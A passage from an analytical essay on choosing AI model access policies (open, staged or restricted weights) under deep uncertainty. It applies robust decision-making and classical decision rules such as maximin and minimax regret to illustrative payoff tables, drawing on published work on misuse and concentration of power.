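Staged can also fail if someone in the early group leaks the weights, or a thief takes them, before defenders are ready. If this lowers Staged's payoff in M to 10, Staged no longer passes even at 15, and only Restricted does. An RDM study would reveal this failure in its third step, as a cluster of futures in which misuse is real and the models leak. The participants could then revise the policy. Suppose stronger security and a smaller early group lower Staged's payoff by 5 points in every state when there is no leak, but keep it at 25 in M if there is one. The revised option scores 80, 30 and 50 without a leak, and it passes at 15 whether or not the models leak.

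### Resilience and "no regret" policies

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor name robustness as a criterion for AI policy, which is unusual among open-access advocates, but they do not carry out a robust decision-making study. Their main recommendation is resilience, which they describe as acting before harm occurs to be better able to limit the damage.

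Robustness and resilience overlap, but *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) defines a robust policy as one that keeps working towards its goals through shocks, while resilience emphasises returning to a stable condition afterwards. For example, a hospital that can treat patients during a cyberattack is robust in this sense, while one that shuts down and restores its systems within a day is resilient.

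Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity for good policy and technical defences, through research funding, transparency rules for developers and more technical expertise in government;
- measures that help however AI develops, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and encouraging defenders to adopt AI;
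- measures that help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control, such as open model releases and having several competing regulators.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope people on all sides can support them. Such policies still cost money and take up attention, so a government can regret choosing one over another. But they can change which access policies are acceptable. Suppose better public health and cyber defences raise every option's payoff in M by 20 points. The gaps between the options stay the same, so expected value and minimax regret rank them as before. But if the threshold is 30, Open now passes alongside Staged because its score in M has risen to 30, while Restricted still fails because it scores 20 in C. If the threshold is 40, Staged now passes, where no option did before. Anyone who judges policies by a minimum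 standard therefore has a reason to settle the defences before arguing about release.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND researcher Jackson (2026) argues for the same kind of spending on competitive grounds. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become routine, and sketches four futures in which AI brings the same large benefits but different amounts of harm. A country that loses the race to develop advanced AI could still end up with a larger net benefit than the winner if it manages accidents better. This advantage grows as accidents become more serious and spread more easily. Jackson wrote the futures by hand, did not simulate policies in them, and did not use them to compare open with restricted access.

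The agreement ends with the fourth group. If loss of control is one of the futures being tested, open release may fail in that future, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede. They recommend open release anyway because they think AI will probably remain a normal technology, so their support for open models does not follow from robustness alone.

Their robustness argument against restriction is stronger, because a society that relied on limiting access would have few other defences if the limits failed. The July 2026 letter that Microsoft published makes the related claim that a small number of closed models are "single points of failure". The signatories say closed models can be breached, be misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They don't present this as an RDM argument, but analysts could test it by simulating a breach at one provider and counting the hospitals, banks and agencies that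 lose service.

The result would depend more on the number of separate models in use than on their openness. If most companies built on one popular open model, a flaw in it would also affect them all, and its developer could not force them to install a fix. Ten closed providers with different models might be safer in that respect than one dominant open model. Openness helps if it leads to more variety, or if outsiders find flaws the developer would have missed.

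### Testing, tiers and deterrence

Safety advocates also support policies that work as hedges. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei called for mandatory tests of open and closed models, with exemptions for less capable models such as those from start-ups and universities, though he does not use the vocabulary of robust decision-making. He also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which might make open models safer. His proposal comes closest to Staged in the table, because developers would keep the weights until the tests were complete.

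The whole hedge depends on the tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for evaluating open models and reviewed 37 model families released from January 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none. A government that adopted Staged now would rely on tests that most developers of open models do not yet perform.

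*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of access between open and closed. Most models would remain open. If a model passes a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, developers could give the weights only to verified researchers, much as access to databases of human genetic and medical records is already restricted. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't let them download the weights. The paper does not call this robust decision-making either, but with more tiers, one wrong judgement about a model need not lead to either full release or total secrecy.

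They also ask whether some future models will be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They think withholding access might be the safest course, especially if many governments and experts agreed to it. The tiered policy would then become the same as Restricted, with the same low payoff in C. To pass in C, a tiered policy would also need either a limit on how long a small group could hold such a model alone or independent control over that group.

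Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe their plan as "a robust strategy". It has three parts:

- Deterrence: if one state makes a bid to dominate the others with AI, its rivals sabotage the project, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The three authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.
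- Nonproliferation: governments track advanced chips and help to secure model weights, so that terrorists can't obtain dangerous systems.
- Competitiveness: states strengthen their economies and armies with AI and manufacture chips at home.

The plan addresses both dangers in the table. Nonproliferation is meant to improve the result in M, and deterrence is meant to stop one state from gaining what the authors call a strategic monopoly. The authors argue for the plan by analogy with nuclear history and don't stress-test it. A stress test would start with the plan's main assumptions: that rivals can detect a dangerous project in time, that sabotage is relatively easy, and that the target does not respond with war. The authors recognise the risk of war and recommend clear rules of escalation and data centres far from cities. Deterrence between states also does little to stop a government or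 company from using a restricted model against its own country's citizens.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation because they think it makes society less resilient, while Hendrycks and his co-authors make it one of three parts of a strategy they call robust. Both can be right about the futures they have in mind. Calling a policy "robust" means little without specifying which futures and harms it has to withstand.

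### Has anyone tested access policies this way?

The American government came close to adopting these methods in 2024. NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, part of its report on open weights, recommended dealing with deep uncertainty by mapping possible futures and making plans with set dates for reconsideration. It cited RAND's work and a related method for adaptive plans. A response to NTIA's consultation from Johns Hopkins University contained a simple adaptive plan. The respondents did not want export controls on open models yet, but they wanted the government to prepare controls for models with dangerous biological abilities in case the need arose.

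The agency wrote its report under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The Trump administration's later voluntary safety review apparently excludes open models, so the government has no published trigger for restricting them.

Nobody appears to have published a full RDM study comparing open and restricted access. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* reports no known application of the method to AI governance and proposes building a shared model that policy institutes could adapt. It also warns that if all the institutes used versions of one model, they would tend to make the same mistakes at the same time.

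The nearest substitute is *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Its central idea is that withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get something similar. A foreign intelligence service may steal the weights or use a rival model, while a small hospital's security team goes without. Restriction can therefore delay defenders more than the most capable attackers. The paper treats less skilled attackers as a separate group, and wide release helps them most.

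Commey chose illustrative values for the inputs. In the main case, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to obtain a substitute and defenders about 1.43 years. Early access for defenders comes out best, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards. Commey then varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations and recorded which policy was best in each:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
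|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for defenders, then release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on which combinations Commey chose to run, so they are not probabilities. How they vary across those combinations is more informative. Controlled access is best in 2.5 per cent of combinations when misuse by less skilled attackers is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent when it is in the highest. Its share falls from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent as the ordinary benefits of openness rise.

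Commey counts abuse of power, together with security breaches and service failures, as part of a possible loss from controlled systems. The main case sets this loss at zero. As the loss rises across the range Commey tested, controlled access falls from 25.8 to 12.7 per cent. Assuming zero loss therefore makes restriction look better than it does at higher values.

Commey's study covers the second step of RDM and part of the third. It combines all the harms and benefits into a single score, so a large commercial benefit can offset a loss of political freedom. It also counts how often each policy is best, not how often it is acceptable. A policy could be best more often than any other and still be disastrous in the remaining cases. Apart from choosing the best length for the early-access period, the study does not redesign the policies to deal with their failures.

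### What a full study would need

A full study would keep the two harms separate and set a limit for each before anyone saw the results. The entries below are suggestions, and their figures are invented.

| | Misuse | Abuse of power |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between futures | How much models help novices, how many people attempt attacks, how fast defences improve | How large the controllers' lead is, whether auditors and courts act, how soon rivals catch up |
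| How to measure the harm | Deaths and economic damage each year | Number of independent groups with comparable models, and whether voters or courts can still remove the controllers |
| Possible limit | No attack that kills more than 10,000 people | At least three independent groups, and no period without working elections |

Some of the inputs for misuse are measurable. Laboratory trials can measure how much a model helps a novice, and Commey suggests estimating how soon each group would find a substitute. The inputs for abuse of power are harder to measure, but analysts could follow the method of the terrorism insurance study. They could let the chance that courts and auditors stop an abuser range from 0 to 100 per cent, and report the level below which restriction becomes unacceptable. Safety advocates would then have to argue that real institutions are above that level, which is a more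 specific claim than that the controllers can be trusted.

The study would also need to involve both open-access advocates and safety advocates. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that experts who base their advice on predictions can lose the public's trust when nobody can predict reliably, and that experts, officials and the public should look for robust policies together. Open-access advocates could insist that the study include futures in which a company captures its regulator, and safety advocates could insist that it include futures in which a pandemic spreads before anyone detects it. AI companies would have to supply data about leaks, misuse and their own security, and they might not want the results.

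### Who chooses the futures and the limits?

The most serious objection to RDM is that the analyst's choices determine the answer. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026), a review of modelling methods, lists the ambiguity of the robustness criterion among the criticisms of RDM. The three options in the table show how much this matters. If M and C have separate thresholds, each option can be the only one that passes:

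| Minimum in M | Minimum in C | Only option that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | Open |
| 40 | 15 | Restricted |
| 30 | 50 | Staged |

Someone who tolerates a lot of misuse but almost no abuse of power will end up choosing Open, and someone with the opposite priorities will choose Restricted. Setting the thresholds therefore requires the value judgement that the parties were already arguing about.

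The choice of futures can matter just as much. Suppose the analysts use a single threshold of 50 and count the futures in which each policy passes. Open passes in futures of types N and C, and Restricted passes in futures of types N and M. If the analysts generate 300 futures with misuse and 200 with abuse of power, Restricted passes more often. If they reverse those numbers, Open does. Assigning equal probabilities to states has the same problem, although here a computer produces the list of states.

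Commey measured a version of this effect by repeating the analysis with narrower and wider ranges for the inputs. Controlled access was best in 7.7 per cent of the combinations with the narrow ranges and 32.3 per cent with the wide ones. Open weights with safeguards were best most often in both cases, but their lead shrank to about one percentage point with the wide ranges. An analyst who reported only one set of ranges could have presented controlled access as either a marginal policy or a leading one.

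In an online discussion, *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a supporter of these methods conceded that the complaint about arbitrary scenarios was justified, but pointed to research on how to select them. Another defence is that an RDM study can report the conditions under which the answer changes instead of giving a verdict. The water agency could learn that three conditions together would ruin its plan without knowing whether its 200 futures were representative. That finding depends less on the choice of futures than a count of failures does, provided the futures include the dangerous combination. Setting the failure limit at 10 or 50 per cent above the expected cost could still have changed the count of 120, so the agency's own managers had to set the limit.

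### Robustness and compromise

The search for a policy that everyone can accept can lead to an extreme policy rather than the vague middle course one might fear. Rennels and colleagues found rapid emissions cuts most robust. In the AI example, only Restricted, also an extreme policy, passes if staged models leak and the threshold is 15.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work for AI. The "no regret" measures need no compromise, and partial restrictions on access may combine the disadvantages of both sides' policies. A licensing system could be strict enough to protect a few large companies from competition and still fail to stop attackers.

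Whether a middle course avoids this depends on details that political compromises often leave out. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a period of early access does its job, which means that the selected defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

chance of success = [d / (d + a)] × [1 − e^(−(d + a)t)]

Here t is the length of the period in years, d is the yearly rate at which defenders finish their work, and a is the yearly rate at which attackers find substitutes. With Commey's main values (d = 2.5, a = 0.95 and t = 1.72), the chance of success is about 72 per cent. If defenders need two years on average (d = 0.5) and attackers need three months (a = 4), a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. Extending it indefinitely would raise that only to 11.1 per cent.

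## Choosing among the rules

On the original table, maximin chooses Restricted, while minimax regret and equal probabilities choose Open. A decision-maker needs a reason to trust one rule over another besides liking the option it chooses. One way to find a reason is to list the conditions any sensible rule should meet and check which rules meet them.

### Requirements that no rule can meet

The mathematician John Milnor tried this in a RAND memorandum that became a book chapter in 1954. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules for choosing without probabilities by the requirements they satisfy. All the rules in question rank options consistently and ignore the names of the states. The disputed requirements are these:

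- **Dominance:** if one option is never worse than another and is better in at least one state, the chooser should prefer it.
- **Common bonus:** adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state should not change the choice.
- **Added options:** putting another option on the list should not change the ranking of the existing ones.
- **Split states:** dividing one state into two with identical payoffs should not change the choice.

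Milnor showed that no rule can meet every requirement a reasonable person might set. A rule that meets the common-bonus and added-options requirements, along with the basic ones, has to treat the states as equally likely. But then splitting one state into two can change the rule's answer.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves a similar conflict without the common bonus. Suppose option X scores 2 in one state and 1 in another, while Y scores 1 and 2. They are equally good, since nothing favours either. If the second state is split in two, X scores 2, 1, 1 and Y scores 1, 2, 2, and they should still be equal. A third option, Z, scores 2, 2, 1. These are Y's scores in a different order, so Z is equal to Y and therefore to X. But Z matches X in two states and scores higher in the other, so by dominance Z is better than X.

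Every rule therefore breaks something:

| Rule | Dominance | Common bonus | Added options | Split states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | breaks | breaks | meets | meets |
| Hurwicz's rule | breaks | breaks | meets | meets |
| Minimax regret | breaks | meets | breaks | meets |
| Equal probabilities | meets | meets | meets | breaks |
| Leximin | meets | breaks | meets | breaks |

Suppose a new vaccine gives both options a common bonus of 15 points in M, the state in which misuse is real. Open now scores 25 there, while Restricted's worst payoff is still 20, in C, where controllers abuse their power. Maximin switches from Restricted to Open, although the gap between the options hasn't changed in any state. Hurwicz's rule also switches if the weight on the worst payoff is 0.9. A supporter of maximin can defend the switch by arguing that the vaccine removed the disaster that made Open unacceptable,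 and that someone who cares about avoiding disaster should respond to that.

Breaking dominance is harder to defend. Suppose better security raises Restricted from 50 to 55 in M and changes nothing else. Restricted is now plainly better, but its worst payoff is still 20, its best 60 and its largest regret 70, so maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret all treat the two versions as equally good. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) traces the fault in Hurwicz's rule to its use of only the best and worst payoffs. Giving some weight to the payoffs in between would restore dominance, but Gustafsson's proof shows that the rule would then depend on how the chooser divides up the states.

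The standard complaint against equal probabilities is that people can describe the same world in many ways, as Maskin (1979) observes. Gustafsson replies that every plausible rule has this problem, which weakens the complaint. Maximin avoids the problem only by ignoring some improvements.

Gustafsson suggests counting two states as different if some possible option would have different results in them. DNA screening would hinder a biological attack but not a cyberattack, so the biosecurity specialist may list the two attacks separately. Breaking up a monopoly would stop a company from abusing its power but not a military faction, so the competition lawyer may list those two threats separately. Gustafsson accepts that this principle would probably produce a huge number of states.

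So choosing a rule means deciding which fault to tolerate, and experts disagree. Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, calls minimax regret a "non-starter" because adding options can change its ranking. Manski doesn't consider this a good reason to reject the rule. TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) favour assigning equal probabilities to the states, because they treat whether adding options changes the ranking as the most important test for their own field, and whether splitting a state does so as unimportant. Treating splits as unimportant would be strange for AI access, where the parties disagree about how to list the threats.

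When the possible payoffs in different states overlap, maximin is the only rule that meets Milnor's standard set of requirements, one of which is that tossing a coin between two equally good options must be at least as good as either. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) shows that this result depends on the overlap. Suppose misuse would be so terrible that every outcome in M is worse than every outcome in the other states. Maximin then compares only the earlier scores in M, −490 for Open and −450 for Restricted, and chooses Restricted. A rule that ignores M and applies maximin to the remaining states also meets Milnor's requirements, but it chooses Open by 90 to 20. Anyone who thinks the most extreme catastrophe should decide the choice therefore needs a further argument.

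### The odds implied by a choice

Defenders of expected value think it is a mistake to look for a rule that doesn't use probabilities, because every choice can be read as a bet. Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions chooses as though maximising expected value with some set of probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* explains that an observer could infer numerical probabilities from a person's bets if those bets were orderly enough.

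One of those conditions, the sure-thing principle, is that a state in which two options have the same result should not affect the choice between them. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, considers it one of two "absolutely compelling" requirements for serious policy decisions. He argues that these two requirements, together with the basic laws of probability, are enough to establish the expected-value rule.

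In the original table, Restricted has the higher expected value only if m, the probability of misuse, exceeds 0.5 + 0.375c, where c is the probability that controllers abuse their power. Someone who chooses Restricted by maximin therefore acts as if misuse were more likely than not. If Open scored 10,000 in N, where neither danger is real, maximin would still choose Restricted, but an expected-value maximiser would do so only if the chance of N were below about 0.4 per cent.

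The vaccine example raises a worse problem for maximin. The vaccine adds 15 points to both options in M, so it can't change which has the higher expected value, but maximin switches anyway. No single set of probabilities gives the option it chooses the higher expected value both times. Minimax regret has the same problem, because adding a ban to the available options makes it switch from Open to Restricted.

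One reply is that people can act as if something were likely without believing it. *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* points out that the preferences in these theorems also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. An observer who infers probabilities from someone's choices has therefore found only one set of beliefs that fits those choices, and the person may not hold them.

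Bets can also satisfy all of Savage's conditions for consistency and still imply the wrong odds. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, gives the example of a gambler who feels lucky at roulette. Savage himself thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside what he called a small world, in which people can work out in advance how they would respond to anything they might learn. Binmore says scientific research is not a small world, because nobody can guess what possibilities future researchers will consider. Powerful AI is not a small world either, since it is changing research itself.

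Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that making up a probability can be less rational than admitting ignorance. They imagine an official deciding whether to give newborn babies a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, in unknown numbers. The official will have to face bereaved parents either way, and could not defend the decision with an arbitrary figure. They make the same point about a government considering war with a country suspected of building nuclear weapons. If the government would attack at a 90 per cent probability that the suspicion is true but not at 20 per cent, it can't justify an attack by simply choosing 90.

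They see two ways out: keeping to a default, such as peace, or guarding against the worst case. They admit that neither is perfectly rational. Both would help less with AI access than they would help the official or the government, because people dispute which default to use and each option has its own worst case.

False precision also does harm. Manski describes "dueling certitudes", in which analysts make exact but contradictory predictions from different assumptions. If one institute announced that m is 0.7 and another that it is 0.2, officials could quote whichever suited them, and neither figure would show how little anyone knows. Manski argues that scientists who want people to trust their claims to knowledge should be honest about what they don't know. Farber adds that when two models have completely different implications, the truth may be unlike either, so a precise average of the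 two could mislead.

These replies show that a maximin chooser need not believe the implied odds, but the odds are still a useful check. Suppose a regulator chooses Restricted on the original table and someone points out that this implies an m above one half. The regulator can consistently defend maximin by answering that a score of 10 is intolerable at any credible probability. If the regulator instead answers that misuse is quite likely, that relies on a probability after all, and the regulator should give at least a range. When misuse is scored as a catastrophe, at −310, choosing Restricted implies only that m is above 0.1 + 0.075c, which many people would accept.

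### When one danger brings on the other

Misuse and abuse of power could each lead to the other, although the table lists them as separate worlds. A terrorist attack carried out with an open model might frighten a country into accepting emergency rule. A milder example would be the ban on open weights predicted in Astral Codex Ten after a small AI-assisted attack, which would leave powerful models with a few providers when people were least inclined to question the government. Dynamite, whose history Narayanan and Kapoor describe, is a modest precedent because it contributed to the growth of FBI surveillance.

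In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute disputes Zuckerberg's claim that wide access to AI leads to a safe balance of power. Wroe doubts that billions of people with powerful AI would reach a stable balance, since nuclear strategists found it hard with two main players. Even if they did, he adds, a period of "cyber and other security carnage" might come first and permanently ruin the future Zuckerberg hopes for.

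Restriction can also lead to misuse, because thieves may steal the weights of a closed model. The companies warned in their July letter that attackers can breach closed models, and Commey's study allows for a foreign intelligence service stealing one. Astral Codex Ten estimated in August 2026 that closed models were about six months ahead of open ones. A thief could therefore have abilities that defenders relying on open models would not get for months, while the controllers kept whatever powers the restriction had given them.

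Let L be a state in which both dangers arrive together whichever option people choose:

| Option | N | M | C | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Restricted | 60 | 50 | 20 | 0 |

The options score the same in L, as they do in the authoritarian state that Amodei fears, and the rules give the same results in both cases. Maximin produces a tie, leximin chooses Restricted, and minimax regret still chooses Open. An expected-value maximiser can ignore L as long as it is equally likely under both options.

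The links matter more when they affect only one option. If an attack with an open model always led to emergency rule, Open's payoff in M might fall from 10 to 0. In the original three states, maximin would still choose Restricted, whose worst payoff is 20, compared with 0 for Open. Minimax regret would still choose Open, whose largest regret is 50, compared with 70 for Restricted.

Theft makes a much bigger difference, because the case for restricting access depends on keeping the weights secure at least some of the time. If attackers in M always stole the restricted models, and Restricted's payoff there fell from 50 to 0, Open would be better in all three states and no rule that respects dominance could choose Restricted. If theft succeeded with probability t, Restricted's average payoff in M would be 50(1 − t), which is below Open's 10 when t is above 80 per cent.

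### Who is choosing, and for whom

A private person can choose a cautious or daring rule to suit their temperament, because they bear most of the consequences. When someone decides on access to powerful AI, other people bear most of the consequences. A developer exposes people around the world to misuse if it publishes a model's weights, and may gain power over them if it keeps the weights. A government exposes its citizens to the risk of abuse if it restricts access, and to the risk of attack if it permits open release.

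Peres (2021) argues that social norms call for prudence in decisions made for other people, which supports maximin, and thinks the rule's simplicity makes it easier for people to agree on. Harsanyi draws the opposite conclusion about public policy. Expected value does suit a government that takes many small, independent risks, because gains and losses largely average out and most people will benefit from some policies and lose from others. An access policy is one large risk, and the people who lose may be dead or unable to vote. Peres's appeal to prudence is therefore more convincing here, but it doesn't determine which of the two dangers a government should be prudent about.

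*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) calls a decision objectively rational if the chooser can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the chooser that it is wrong. In the paper's model, an option meets the objective standard if it has the higher expected value under every credible probability. Neither Open nor Restricted does with the original ranges for m and c. The subjective standard compares options by their lowest expected value, which narrowly favours Open.

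The second standard may be enough for a person making a private decision. A government that forces a policy on people should come closer to meeting the first, since it owes them reasons they could accept. Where the evidence doesn't allow that, as with these ranges, the government can at least make the decision openly, let a legislature or court reverse it, and look for a policy that more people would accept.

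Officials may also prefer a rule for reasons that don't help the public. TU Delft recommends minimax regret for elected politicians who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. But voters can trace the deaths from an attack to the model that enabled it, while nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a withheld model had helped to find a cure. A politician who wants to avoid blame might therefore exaggerate the regret in M and neglect the regret in N.

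State C raises a conflict of interest because the government may be one of the controllers. When it scores Restricted in C, or leaves C off the list, it is judging its own trustworthiness. Manski notes that economists studying democracies try to base welfare measures on the population's values, not on a dictator's preferences. By that standard, neither the government nor the companies that would hold the models should set the payoffs in C alone.

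An international body would include countries with different payoffs. Suppose Restricted scores 20 in C for the country where the controllers live, because its courts have some power over them, but only 5 for a country with no such influence. Maximin then chooses Restricted for the first country and Open for the second, even if both agree on the facts. Open Forum argues that countries other than the United States and China should have a say because the risks of AI reach them too. Wroe uses this argument to support safeguards, but those countries could also use it to demand access. A decision rule can't settle whose payoffs should count, so the body would need voting rights or some other way to combine them.

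### Tests of fair use

No theorem selects the rule, but readers can still tell whether someone is using one fairly. Manski warns against choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion, and a choice of rule can be misused in the same way. Three tests make this harder:

1. Apply the same rule and the same standard of evidence to both risks.
2. Fix the rule before filling in the table.
3. Report which single input would change the answer.

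The first test doesn't require the same policy for every danger. Zuckerberg exempts biological threats from the balance-of-power strategy, and Wroe infers from this that the strategy can't be very reliable against cyberattacks. But engineers can often repair software in weeks, while vaccines can take years, so the same rule could favour open release for hacking tools but not for biological ones. The exemption would be unfair only if it came from a different rule or standard.

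The second test should also cover the list of options, since adding an option can change the result under minimax regret. Wroe objects that supporters of open access compare it with authoritarian control and leave out regulation by elected governments. Wroe also compares open release to giving everyone on Earth "very big guns", which makes open release look worse by leaving out most of its benefits.

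For the third test, an analyst can vary one payoff and hold the others fixed. In the original table, the natural candidate is Open's payoff in M, because it measures how bad misuse would be:

| Rule | Restricted wins if Open's payoff in M is below |
|---|---|
| Maximin | 20 |
| Hurwicz's rule, with a weight of 0.7 on the worst payoff | about 3 |
| Minimax regret | −20 |
| Equal probabilities for N, M and C | −60 |
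| Expected value, with m at 0.2 and c at 0.1 | −125 |

The choice among these five rules matters only if that payoff lies between −125 and 20. If an advocate says where it lies and why, opponents can dispute a specific claim.

Zuckerberg's argument that hoarding models is the most dangerous course fails the first test. He asks for humility about biological attacks because they have few precedents, but doesn't apply the same caution to a laboratory's superintelligence, which has no precedent. If his argument is read as maximin, its conclusion would reverse if an engineered pandemic were worse than abuse by that laboratory. Tokson explicitly invokes maximin but applies it only to the dangers of AI, not to those of regulation. If someone used Tokson's argument to defend Restricted, the answer would change once abuse by the controllers scored below 10.
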